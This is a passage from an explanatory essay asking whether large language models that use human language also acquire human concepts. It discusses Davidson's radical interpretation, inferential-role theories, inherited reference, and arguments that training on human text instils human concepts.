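# Do AI systems that use human language also take on human concepts?

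## What it means to share a concept

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of human writing and produces text in response to what a user types. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products that run on such models. The models use human words fluently, and many people suppose that they therefore have human concepts too. On this view, a program that uses "seal", "promise" and "blue" correctly must sort animals, commitments and colours much as people do. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether the models share human concepts and, if they do, whether that was inevitable.

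Here, a concept is a way of grouping or distinguishing things that a thinker can use in judgement and inference. Someone with the concept of a cat can tell cats from other animals. If they hear that a neighbour has a cat, they can also infer that the neighbour probably buys meat for it. Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing a concept is. *Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2023), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes three main views: concepts are mental representations, abilities such as telling cats from non-cats, or abstract objects, roughly the meanings of words. People who hold any of these views can accept the definition above, because it describes what a concept allows a thinker to do.

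Linguistic competence is the ability to produce and respond to sentences as a fluent speaker would, regardless of the internal process. Between people, it is usually good evidence of shared concepts. A teacher who hears a pupil define a haiku correctly will assume that the pupil can also recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this inference works for people but can fail for a model. People misunderstand any given concept in only a few ways, so a good exam needs only a small set of questions that nobody who misunderstands the concept in one of those ways would answer entirely correctly. If a model can misunderstand the concept in ways that no human would, it could answer every exam question correctly and still misapply the concept elsewhere.

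To find out whether this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce an example, and about as often when asked to edit one. When telling examples from non-examples, they scored 0.55, where 0 is perfect and 1 is guessing. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not follow it, and then correctly judged that its lines did not rhyme. Newer systems have replaced all seven models, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones, but the argument about exams does not depend on the rates. The argument also applies to failures. Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a system may fail a task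 for reasons unrelated to the ability in question, so success and failure are both only provisional evidence about competence.

### How a language model is made

A language model is an artificial neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. In the first stage of training, pretraining, developers feed the network text and code from websites, books and articles, often trillions of words. At each point in the text, the network computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. After enough pretraining, the network will continue "To be or not to" with "be", and almost any other text plausibly, but it does not yet reliably follow instructions.

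Post-training turns this network into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good replies, and then on people's rankings of alternative replies. For recent models, they add tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or code that must pass a test. The model learns to write out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and the training reinforces whatever working tends to lead to a correct answer. This matters for whether the model shares human concepts, because the training can reinforce a method that no person would use. Predicting human writing, by contrast, is easier for a network that tracks the distinctions people make when they write.

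The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, which every layer revises based on the surrounding tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, the numbers for "it" come to reflect its link with "class". These numbers are the network's internal activity. A pattern in them counts as an internal representation if it tracks some regularity and the network uses it in computation. Millière and Buckner illustrate how researchers test for both conditions with the sentence opening "The keys to the cabinet", which should be followed by "are", not "is". A simple classifier, called a probe, may be able to tell from the activity whether the subject is singular or plural, which shows that the activity contains this information. If the model starts to get its verbs wrong after researchers erase the information, the model was using it. A feature is a component of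 the activity that researchers isolate and try to label in this way.

Millière and Buckner also warn against concluding that a model only predicts words because its developers first trained it to predict them. The training objective shaped the system but doesn't fully describe what it does. The same caution applies to the opposite inference, that whatever the network built from its training text must be humanlike because humans wrote the text.

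### Four senses of sharing a concept

Suppose Ana works in a harbour where seals come ashore every day, and Ben lives far inland and knows about seals only from books. Whether they share the concept of a seal depends on what "sharing" means.

Saying that two people share a concept might mean that they sort the same cases together. If Ana and Ben each pick out the seals in a pile of photographs, they will mostly choose the same animals. They may disagree about a sea lion, which Ben counts as a seal and Ana does not.

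One might mean that they draw the same inferences. The pattern of inferences that lead to and from the use of a word is its inferential role. Both of them conclude that a seal breathes air, but only Ana concludes that it will go for an open crate of fish. Ordinary speakers differ in similar ways. When Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked people about the features of animals, most agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, and they split over whether seals are graceful. (Some of that split may come from different ideas of what "graceful" means.)

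Two people can refer to the same thing while holding different beliefs about it. If Ben thought that seals were fish, he and Ana would still be talking about the same animals, and he would be wrong about them. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam built theories of reference on cases like this, in which a word refers to something through a chain of earlier uses rather than through what the speaker knows. People can also reason with a word in the same way but refer to different things. Putnam imagined a distant planet with a liquid that looks and behaves like water but is a different substance. People there would reason with the word "water" just as people on Earth do, but they would be referring to that other substance.

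The last sense concerns internal representations. When Ana uses the word, she may draw on remembered noise and smell, while Ben may draw on remembered sentences. Their representations could differ a good deal even if they gave the same answer to every question about seals.

A language model is closer to Ben than to Ana because it relies mostly on text, although many current models also take in images. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, think a model can still have meaning despite this. On their view, meaning comes from conceptual role, the relations among a system's internal states, and models probably capture important parts of it. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues instead that even if a model reproduced human patterns of inference, its states need not have the content of human concepts (what those concepts are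 about), because human inferential roles rest on bodily experience and shared norms. Millière and Buckner describe a proposal by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen that does not depend on inference. On this proposal, a model's word "seal" could refer to seals because its training text belongs to a chain of uses that leads back to the animals.

These writers disagree about metasemantics, the account of what gives a word or state its content. Better measurement of models' inferences could settle whether a model shares human concepts in the inferential sense, but it would not resolve the dispute over reference.

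None of the four senses requires a model to have experiences. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied and experiential understanding that people have. A system could have a good deal of functional understanding without the other kind.

### Concepts and ways of thinking

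Having human concepts is also different from reasoning by the steps a person would take. Two people can have the same concepts of number and multiplication but work out 7 times 99 differently, one by multiplying digit by digit and the other by subtracting 7 from 700. Conversely, two judges can apply the same rule about vehicles by the same steps and reach opposite verdicts because they disagree about what counts as a vehicle.

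Language models share some of people's reasoning habits. People are more likely to accept an invalid argument when they find its conclusion believable, and Millière and Buckner report experiments by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues in which language models showed the same bias. This similarity concerns how conclusions are reached, so it is not direct evidence about concepts. A chain of thought in plain English also does not establish that the model reasoned as the English suggests. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that whether the written steps are logically valid can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is right.

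### The necessity claim and the training claim

People who say that language models have human concepts may be making either of two claims. The necessity claim is that nothing could be competent in a human language without having largely human concepts. The weaker training claim is that models trained on human text do in fact acquire largely human concepts, though this was not inevitable.

Experiments mostly measure overlap between models and people. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT-4 to rate how alike pairs of colours were, giving it only the colours' numerical codes. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.84, where 1 is perfect. The correlation was 0.92 for musical pitch. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the result is typical of the available evidence.

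Such results support the training claim, at least for the sense of "concept" that the experiment measures. They do not separately support the necessity claim, because a competent model trained on human text would produce the same ratings whether competence requires human concepts or the training just happens to instil them. Similarly, a naturalist who had studied only birds would find feathers on every flying animal in the study, but would be wrong to conclude that flight requires feathers.

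Defending the necessity claim therefore requires an argument about what competence consists in. A single fluent speaker with largely non-human concepts would still refute the claim. One exception would not necessarily refute the training claim, which is about what training usually produces. A defender of necessity might reply that such a speaker is not really competent. But competence, as defined above, is a matter of what a speaker produces, so the defender would have to propose a more demanding definition and give a reason to adopt it that does not assume the conclusion.

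Whether either claim is true may also depend on which sense of "concept" is meant. For instance, training might lead a model to sort things as people do while its internal representations stay unlike anything in a brain.

### How far human concepts vary

People do not all have the same concepts, which complicates any comparison with models. Where English has "blue", Russian speakers have to choose between two basic words, *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones. In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* (2007), Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues reported that Russian speakers told two blues apart faster when the colours fell on opposite sides of this boundary. The advantage vanished when participants did a verbal task at the same time, which suggests that it depended on language. Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020) repeated the task and found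 no gain in speed at the boundary between the two blues, but did find one between *goluboy* and green. They also found that Russian speakers drew a sharper line between the two blues than English speakers drew between "light blue" and "dark blue".

The difference in naming is therefore well established, but its effect on perception is in doubt. English speakers can see and describe the difference between pale and dark blue. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) discusses the same example and states that having a word and having a representation are separate properties.

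Labels can nevertheless affect representations, at least in an artificial network. *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* describes a simulation that compared a network given the Russian labels with a purely perceptual version. The labels raised the average number of units unique to particular blue shades from 26.4 to 29.1. They also raised the average number of units shared by green shades, which all had the same label, from 6.1 to 15.8.

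Marjieh and colleagues found the Russian distinction in GPT-4 as well. They asked people and the model to name 330 colours from a list of 15 names. When prompted in Russian, the model mainly chose *siniy* for 18 colours and *goluboy* for 33, compared with 29 and 26 for Russian speakers. It therefore used *goluboy*, the word for lighter blue, for more colours than people did. When prompted in English, GPT-4 was the closest to English speakers of the three GPT models compared. It is hard to say which community's concept of blue such a system has, and it may have several.

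Concepts also vary among speakers of the same language. Marti and colleagues asked people questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Participants gave the same answer 88% of the time when asked again, yet two people picked at random were as likely to disagree as to agree. The researchers estimated from the answers that at least ten to thirty variants of meaning exist for even common nouns. Most participants were unaware of this variation and tended to expect about two thirds of others to agree with them, whatever the true figure was. These differences concern similarity and inference, and participants who disagreed could still have been referring to the same birds.

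*Shared structure of fundamental human experience revealed by polysemy network* presents evidence of common structure in the basic vocabularies of different languages, and describes the universalist view that concepts such as sun and water are part of human cognition. But people may not need to share concepts to communicate successfully. Kabbach and Herbelot (2021) reach this conclusion in *Avoiding Conflict*, using computer models of word meaning, and describe successful communication as avoiding conflict more than reaching agreement. If this is right, an easy conversation between a person and a model is weak evidence that they share concepts. It also means that a model could count as having human concepts without matching an average person, as long as its concepts fell within the range found among people.

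The best-known argument for the necessity claim comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who questioned whether we can make sense of a speaker with a radically different conceptual scheme (the whole system of concepts through which a thinker or community sorts the world). *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* draws on his critique in discussing language models. Defenders of the training claim rely instead on what human text contains. They can draw on Rothschild (2024), who in *Language and Thought* attributes the models' general reasoning to natural language, a compressed medium that keeps the facts people care about and drops other detail. Others take non-human concepts seriously, including Eklund, who in *AI and Alien Languages* considers AI systems as language users that may be very different from us, and Pierucci and colleagues, who propose that a model may use distinctions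 for which people have no adequate concept. There is also disagreement about the value of inherited concepts, which some think limit what an AI system could discover and others think help people understand and check it.

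## The argument that speaking a language requires its concepts

Anyone who argues that speaking a language requires its concepts has to say what competence in a language involves beyond producing the right sentences. Philosophers of language have given at least three answers. A competent speaker might have to use words in a way other people can interpret, master the inferences that go with the words, or belong to the community that uses them. Each answer leads to a different argument that a fluent speaker of English must have largely human concepts.

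### Davidson's case against alien schemes

By the early 1970s, several writers had suggested that people could have conceptual schemes so different that neither side could express what the other believed. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn wrote that scientists in different traditions live in different worlds. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf claimed that Hopi contained a metaphysics that could not be matched with that of English. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1973) argued that nobody could make good sense of differences this deep. He pointed out that Whorf had used English to explain what Hopi sentences mean, and that Kuhn had described the old science in modern terms.

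Davidson begins by arguing that people with different conceptual schemes must speak different languages, but that speakers of different languages can share a scheme if each language translates into the other. A scheme therefore corresponds to a set of languages that translate into one another, and someone with an alien scheme would speak a language that we could not translate into ours. Davidson then asks whether we can make sense of such a language, first supposing that we could translate none of it and then that we could translate only part.

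If we could translate none of what seemed to be a language, we would need some other reason to call it one. Davidson believes that any evidence that an activity is speech is also evidence that we can interpret it. But he does not start from this, because that would make translatability part of the definition of a language. He looks instead for a test that does not mention translation, and considers whether something is a language if it organises the world or fits the evidence.

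Organising something means arranging the several things in it. A person can arrange the shoes and shirts in a closet, but would be baffled if told to arrange the closet itself without touching its contents. A language that organised the world would therefore have to pick out objects in it. We could tell that it did so only if we picked out many of the same objects, and then we could translate much of the language.

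The idea of fitting the evidence also fails. Sentences that fit all possible evidence are true, so an alien scheme would be largely true but untranslatable. Davidson thinks we do not understand truth well enough, apart from translation, to apply this description. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to entail, for every sentence in it, a statement of when that sentence is true. A theory for German, for example, must entail that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Here "snow is white" translates the German sentence. We would have to translate the alien sentences in the same way to say what would make them true.

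This last step is open to doubt. Suppose a harbour pilot shouts directions in a language an observer doesn't know, and the crews who obey him never run aground. Before she could translate any of it, the observer would have good reason to think that most of what he shouts is right. Davidson could answer that she has already begun to interpret him by watching what the crews do after each shout. That is a fair reply, but it shows only that she can learn his language, not that hers already contains equivalent words.

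### Radical interpretation and the principle of charity

To deal with partial failures of translation, Davidson describes what he calls radical interpretation, the task of working out what a speaker means without assuming we already know what any of their words mean. At best, the interpreter can tell which sentences the speaker holds true and in what circumstances. But whether a speaker holds a sentence true depends on both what the sentence means and what the speaker believes, and the interpreter knows neither.

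His example involves ketches and yawls, two kinds of sailing boat that both have two masts and differ in where the smaller one stands. A ketch sails past, and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, in which case he uses the word as you do and has a false belief. But if his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, it is more likely that he uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch and has a true belief. Both readings fit the boat and the sentence, so you choose the one that leaves him with the more reasonable beliefs. You can do so only because you assume that he sees the boat and that most of his other words mean what yours do.

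An interpreter has no such background with a complete stranger. Davidson argues that the only way to begin is to assume that the stranger is right about most things, and to match each sentence with conditions that hold when the stranger accepts it. This is the principle of charity. The name is a little misleading, because he thinks the interpreter has no choice. Without assuming a good deal of agreement, the interpreter could not identify any particular disagreement. The interpreter can still conclude that the stranger has made mistakes, if those mistakes can be explained.

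Davidson concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that another speaker's concepts or beliefs were radically different from ours, and that no general principle settles whether a given disagreement is due to the speaker's concepts or beliefs. Not every defender of the argument rests it on charity. *Talking lions and lion talk* (1989) attributes the argument's force to a further principle, the Strong Discrimination Principle, so an objection to charity might not defeat it.

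### How far the argument reaches

People usually interpret the output of language models without difficulty and judge most of the sentences to be true. Someone who follows Davidson could therefore argue that if a model is a speaker at all, its concepts must be largely human. On this view, nobody could identify a fluent speaker whose concepts were mostly non-human, because being able to interpret the speaker would be evidence that its concepts were mostly human.

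Davidson did not go as far as claiming that speaking a language requires its concepts. He wrote that it would be equally wrong to say that all speakers share a common conceptual scheme, because if we cannot intelligibly say that schemes differ, we cannot intelligibly say that they are one. His conclusion also concerns what an interpreter could judge, whereas the claim that speaking requires concepts is about what speakers have. His wider theory narrows this gap by linking what a speaker means to what an interpreter would correctly take them to mean, but people who reject that theory have no reason to move from a conclusion about interpreters to one about speakers.

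His argument also allows for local differences. He accepts that one language may contain a predicate with no match in another, and says that we can make sense of such a failure of translation when the translation around it succeeds. A model could therefore share most of our concepts and still have many for which we have no equivalent.

Donald Davidson did not think that familiar words were evidence of familiar concepts. He imagines a Minister of Scientific Language who wants people to talk about physiological states instead of emotions and thoughts. A citizen who obeys may simply use the new phrases in the old way, so we cannot tell from his vocabulary whether his concepts have changed. Similarly, a model may write in English without having human concepts, and only the way it uses words can show what it means by them.

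Mancoridis and colleagues found that GPT-4o broke the ABAB rhyme scheme it had just explained. Its explanation and its later verdict that its lines did not rhyme both fit the ordinary meaning of "ABAB", so it is simpler to say that it has roughly our concept and failed to apply it while writing than that it means something unusual by the word. If it had defended the lines as good ABAB verse, there would have been a stronger case for reinterpreting the word, as there was with "yawl". Someone might object that a person who understood the scheme would not fail in this way, and the principle of charity includes no standard for how strange a mistake can be and still be explicable.

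The argument is also limited because the interpreter works only from sentences and the circumstances in which speakers accept them. The interpreter would therefore interpret two systems the same way if they produced the same sentences in the same circumstances, even if their internal representations had nothing in common. So the argument cannot rule out that a network uses distinctions its sentences never express. If such a distinction affects which answers the model gives, it plays a part in what the model says, even if the model has no word for it. A defender of the argument then could not deny that the distinction is a concept on the ground that it plays no such part.

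*AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, by the philosophers Cappelen and Dever, gives two reasons why radical interpretation might fail on an AI system even if Davidson's general approach is sound. First, an interpreter might recognise that the system was sorting objects intelligently but find no human category that sorted them the same way. Second, the method relies on beliefs and desires, rational action or knowledge, and an AI system may have none of these. Cappelen and Dever suspect that familiar AI systems have nothing like desires and have states that resemble beliefs only by analogy.

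Davidson could accept the failure to find a matching category if it was local, since we would notice it only by understanding much of what the system was doing. The possible absence of beliefs and desires is more serious, and Cappelen and Dever give it more weight. However, it does not show that the system has non-human concepts. If the system has no beliefs to interpret, radical interpretation gives no result, and Davidson's argument does not establish whether the system's concepts are human. Cappelen and Dever add that people build these systems to satisfy human desires, and that something like radical interpretation might still work if it took this into account.

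### Triangulation and contact with the world

Davidson's account of how beliefs get their content raises another difficulty. Ernie Lepore explains in *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998) that any utterance has many causes, and that an interpreter has to choose among them. If someone says "It's raining", the causes include the rain, the light reaching the speaker's eyes and the lessons in which the speaker learned the words. The interpreter settles on the rain because it is a cause of both the speaker's words and the interpreter's own response. Davidson called this triangulation, since the speaker, the interpreter and the thing they both respond to form a triangle.

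A model that receives only text responds to sentences people wrote about rain, not to rain itself, and text is the only thing that both it and its reader respond to. In his 1990 essay "Turing's Test", Davidson argued that a program that communicated only through text could not use human language meaningfully, because it had too little direct interaction with the things the words are about. By his standards, then, such a program's fluency would not be evidence that it had human concepts.

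The objection is weaker for models that take in images. If a user and a model both respond to a photograph of a ketch, the boat is a cause of both responses. It is less clear whether this is enough for triangulation. The fact that the model receives the photograph as an array of numbers does not by itself rule it out, because people also receive light as a pattern on the retina, and Davidson did not conclude from this that they talk about retinal patterns.

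### One world or several

Two philosophers have debated Davidson's argument in relation to language models. Fazi's *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models* defends the view that a model builds "a world" of its own. She starts from Immanuel Kant's idea that a mind must combine separate representations into a unified whole before it can have any experience. In her view, a language model also combines representations into a whole, though this unity is structural and does not require a self. She argues that because the model has no access to the things words refer to, the result is a representational reality internal to the model, not a picture of our world.

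Her paper replies to Shane Denson, who in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* agrees with her that models produce real language but denies that they have separate worlds. He argues that such a world would be a conceptual scheme of the sort Davidson found unintelligible. When a model makes up a book, readers call this an error because they take the rest of its output to be about the same things as their own sentences. If the model were describing a different world, readers would have no basis for calling it wrong.

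Denson also considers the gap between words and the numbers a model computes with. Nobody can translate those numbers into English, but nobody expects to translate a brain's electrochemical activity into English either. He concludes that because only the output is language, the gap is not a failure of translation between two languages. He also suggests that people give the model contact with the world by serving as its senses, since they report in writing what they see and hear. Fazi had observed that a model connects the English word "sea" with the Italian "mare" but not with childhood summers by the Mediterranean. Denson doubts that a model trained on enough writing from the region would make that association any worse than most speakers of English or Italian.

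Fazi replies that invented facts are errors only from a human point of view. The model produces them the same way it produces everything else, by continuing text in a probable way. She says that people and machines exchange text, but not necessarily its meaning. She distinguishes three worlds: the machine's, the human one and a third that the two share. Visitors from another planet would still come from their own world, and both sides would have to build common ground before they could cooperate.

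She also rejects the charge of relativism. She notes that in Kuhn's later work, failures of translation affect particular groups of related terms, not whole languages. She agrees with the criticism that Davidson wrongly equated interpreting a way of thinking with translating it. An outsider may be able to learn an unfamiliar concept through practice and immersion without finding an equivalent in their own language. This is a good objection to Davidson, and the case of the harbour pilot supports it. But it only allows for concepts we have not yet learned, not for a separate world.

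Her point about invented facts is less persuasive. A gossip who repeats whatever sounds plausible, without caring whether it is true, still says false things about real people. A model's indifference to truth likewise would not show that its sentences were about something else. Denson's argument shows what readers have to assume to interpret the output, but it does not establish that the model represents the things they take the output to be about. He accepts that readers make sense of the output without supposing that the model believes it, so they may be extending charity to the text and the people whose writing it draws on more than to the model.

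The exchange also covers Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we would not be able to understand it. The usual explanation is that words get their meaning from a way of life, and a lion's is too different from ours. Davidson would ask why we should call the lion's noises talk if nobody could understand them. Denson points out that language models present the reverse puzzle, because we understand what they write even though they have no bodies and no life like ours. A likely explanation is that the people who wrote the training text share our way of life, so a model mostly writes about our concerns, whereas a lion would presumably talk about the concerns of lions. The remark is therefore a poor reason to expect a model's sentences to be unintelligible, although one can still ask whether the model understands them as we do.

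### Concepts as roles in inference

Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom held that having a concept is mainly a matter of being able to use it in inferences. A parrot can learn to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red. Brandom used this sort of example to argue that responding reliably to a colour is not enough for having the concept. The parrot does not know that red things are coloured, or that something red all over is not green. A person who understands the word can draw these inferences and recognise claims that conflict with them.

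Sellars and Brandom had in mind inferences that depend on the meanings of words, as well as those of formal logic. If Pittsburgh is west of Philadelphia, then Philadelphia is east of Pittsburgh, and someone who could not see this would not understand "west". Sellars also included the steps from perception to words and from words to action. Brandom added a social requirement. Someone who asserts something takes on a commitment, and other people may demand reasons for it.

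This account gives the most direct argument for the necessity claim. If having a concept consists in mastering a word's inferential role, and competence with the word requires mastering that role, then every competent speaker has the concept. Someone who used "west" exactly as we do in every inference would therefore have our concept of west.

Piantadosi and Hill apply a related theory to language models, using a postage stamp as their main example. Stamps could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house or exist only online, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody has considered all these possibilities in advance, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the things the word refers to cannot determine the concept. Roughly, something is a stamp because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. The concept of a stamp depends on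 the concepts of payment and delivery, and changes with them. Once credit cards become a form of payment, we immediately know that people can buy stamps with them. A model that has learned these connections has acquired part of the concept.

"Meaning without reference in large language models" (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) explains meaning by the relations among a system's internal states, rather than by a public practice of giving reasons, as Brandom does. Whether training on text produces the right relations is then an empirical question. Piantadosi and Hill argue that a model's meanings can't be determined from its architecture, training data or training objective, only by examining how its internal states relate to each other. Their position therefore supports the claim that training on human text produces human concepts more than the claim that speaking a language requires them. They think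 that models have partly humanlike concepts, and that meaning comes in degrees. For example, people had a concept of water before they knew its chemical composition, and the discovery connected it to new concepts such as hydrogen.

Anyone who argues for necessity also has to specify which inferences a speaker must draw to have a concept. If all of them are required, hardly any two people share a concept, and Ana and Ben do not share the concept of a seal. If only a few central ones are required, such as that seals are animals and that they breathe air, a speaker could draw those and still differ from us in most others. The necessity claim would then be easier to defend, but it would imply much less about how the speaker thinks.

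A system that draws human inferences can also draw others. A vet makes inferences about seals that most people would not, and we still say that the vet has the ordinary concept and knows more. A model might connect seals with some pattern in its data that no person has noticed. Whether the model has then enriched our concept or formed a different one depends on how we distinguish the two, and the same question arises about human experts.

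Finally, Sellars's and Brandom's fuller requirements may exclude language models. A text-only model does not move from perception to words. A model can give reasons when a user asks for them, but it is doubtful that it takes responsibility for a claim as a person does. Someone who insists on these requirements can keep the necessity claim, but must then deny that a fluent model is a competent speaker.

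### Reference inherited from a community

Putnam and Tyler Burge argued that what a person's words are about depends partly on other people. Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech. If someone like him points at an elm and says "This is a beech", he says something false, so his word "beech" must still refer to beeches. It does so partly because he is prepared to defer to people who know about trees. Burge described a patient who believes he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only the joints, and we would normally say that the patient has a false belief about arthritis rather than a true belief about some other condition.

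In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) extend this account to language models. They imagine ants that happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and a logic student, Luke, who texts the same sentence. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the result, but the ants have not said anything. Luke knows of Peano only from one mistaken sentence and could not tell him from Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that Luke's word refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

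They argue that if a model learns from the same sentence and then produces it, the important question is whether the model belongs to that community. They do not claim to settle this, but they note that models use language in ordinary ways and look much closer to Luke than to the ants. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only by text on a screen. Most people would accept that Izzy could learn to refer to Peano, despite being cut off from the world in much the same way as a text-only model.

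A system may not even need to belong to the community for its words to refer. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) compare some model outputs to photocopies. The word "Shakespeare" in a photocopy refers to the poet because it is causally connected to the original, even if no one supervises the copying. They apply the same reasoning to a simple program that chooses each word based on the previous thousand or so. It would mostly reproduce passages from its source text, so the words would keep their reference.

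This makes sharing a reference easy, so shared reference gives only limited support to the claim that speaking a language requires its concepts. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still use "elm" to refer to elms. The words on a photocopy still refer to things, though the photocopier has no concepts at all. Even if every word in a model's output referred to what people use it to refer to, the model might group things differently from people or not group them at all.

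Inherited reference does, however, affect how we should describe a model's mistakes. Suppose a model calls a sea lion a seal. If its word "seal" has inherited its reference, the model is wrong about seals, just as Burge's patient is wrong about arthritis, rather than giving the word a new meaning. Someone who thinks the model has expressed a non-human concept needs a reason to set the inherited reference aside. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that a model's words could have a less definite reference than a person's, because its training text comes from many communities. "Football", which different communities use for different games, may be such a word.

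### The view that models have no concepts

Some critics deny that language models have any concepts. If they are right, every fluent model is a counterexample to the claim that speaking a language requires its concepts, unless defenders of the claim deny that the model is competent in the language.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system cannot learn meaning from the form of language alone. In their best-known illustration, as Piantadosi and Hill describe it, an octopus eavesdrops on a conversation between two people on land and learns to use their words correctly, but never encounters the things they discuss. If it suddenly had to pick out a coconut, neither its skill with the word "coconut" nor its knowledge of how that word relates to others would help, because it has never seen the things those other words refer to either.

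Piantadosi and Hill reply that Bender and Koller assume, but do not show, that meaning requires reference. People understand "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", although the first has no object to point to and the second could not exist. In their view, the octopus has a concept of a coconut, but an incomplete one that leaves out such things as how a coconut looks. Mandelkern and Linzen object that training text is more than bare form, because its words have histories that connect them to things. But they acknowledge that they are asking whether a system's words have those connections, while Bender and Koller were asking whether the system could learn them. The octopus's word "coconut" might refer to coconuts even though the octopus could not find one. The thought experiment therefore shows a gap in what a text-only system can do, but it applies less well to a model that can pick out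 a coconut in a photograph.

A second argument concerns what a system is for. Mandelkern and Linzen report the philosopher Patrick Butlin's conclusion that the theories of Putnam and Burge support reference for chatbots but not for language models. One defense of this distinction starts from the idea that a state represents something only if the system needs information about that thing to do its job. A medical chatbot needs information about whether a patient has a rash, and its advice is likely to be wrong if it represents the patient's skin incorrectly. A program whose only job is to continue text needs information about which words tend to follow which, so it may represent the word "rash" without representing rashes.

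The argument that a model lacks concepts because it only predicts words is more convincing for a model fresh from pretraining than for an assistant. Success at some post-training tasks, such as writing code that works, depends on more than the probability of the next word. If concepts are judged by their function, a model trained on these tasks has a stronger case for having them than the pretrained model does. Even the pretrained model may represent more than words, if tracking what a passage describes helps it predict the next word.

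Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, base their argument on speakers' intentions. They imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, believes it is the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is actually a cricket bat. Everyone else can see this and thinks she is talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though another interpretation was more natural for her listeners.

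Hattiangadi and Schoubye find the same dependence on the speaker's intentions in many other sentences. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" and "her" could each refer to either woman. "Malik is quite tall" may be true of a 130-centimetre boy if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, but false if the speaker is comparing him with people in general. Even a word with one settled meaning has it only by convention, and the speaker's intention helps to determine which community's conventions apply. "There is something in the boot" means different things in British and Canadian English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that if language models have no intentions, nothing makes one interpretation of their output correct, so the output is strictly meaningless. They accept that it seems meaningful and that people can gain knowledge from it.

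Deference does not easily answer this argument. If Sita repeats an overheard sentence about a bat, she can mean whatever the original speaker meant. A model's use of "bat" derives from countless uses of both the word for the animal and the word for the club, so the model has no single earlier speaker to defer to.

Mandelkern and Linzen offer a better reply by questioning how much a speaker must intend. Luke wants to talk about whoever proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but he actually talks about Peano, so an intention based on his beliefs does not determine what his word refers to. They find it more plausible that a speaker must intend, at least implicitly, to use a word as the community does. A small child can do this without thinking about communities or reference. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model can, and they warn against holding models to a higher standard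 than children.

Piantadosi and Hill go further and argue that models have intentions in one sense, because their sentences come from internal states that already have conceptual roles. This suggests a way to look for the intention that Hattiangadi and Schoubye think is missing. Researchers could check whether a model's internal activity differs depending on whether it is about to write "bat" for the animal or for the cricket bat, and whether changing that activity changes the rest of the passage. If so, something in the model would distinguish the two meanings before the word appeared. A critic could still deny that this is an intention, for example by arguing that intending requires consciousness or goals of one's own.

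## The argument that training on human text produces human concepts

People used their concepts when they wrote the training text, so a network that learns to predict that text will probably come to track the same concepts. Someone who doubts that speaking a language requires human concepts can still think, for this reason, that language models have them. Evidence can count for or against this causal claim, which may hold for only some concepts.

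### What prediction rewards

Prediction is closely related to compression. If a network gives the next token a probability of p, a suitable code can store that token in about −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. Better prediction therefore lets the same text fit into less space. A network cannot store trillions of words verbatim in its weights, so it can predict them well only by using regularities that recur across many passages.

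Many of these regularities depend on distinctions that the writers made. Suppose a carpenter in a story tells a customer, "It'll be finished by Friday", but hasn't started the work by then. The next page is likely to contain a complaint or an apology. If a neighbour says, "It'll be dry by Friday", and it rains, an apology is much less likely, although the two sentences are almost the same. A network that distinguishes promises from forecasts can predict what follows in both stories, and in thousands of others, without learning each one separately. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a document that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. To continue it correctly, a network needs something equivalent to a method for multiplying large numbers.

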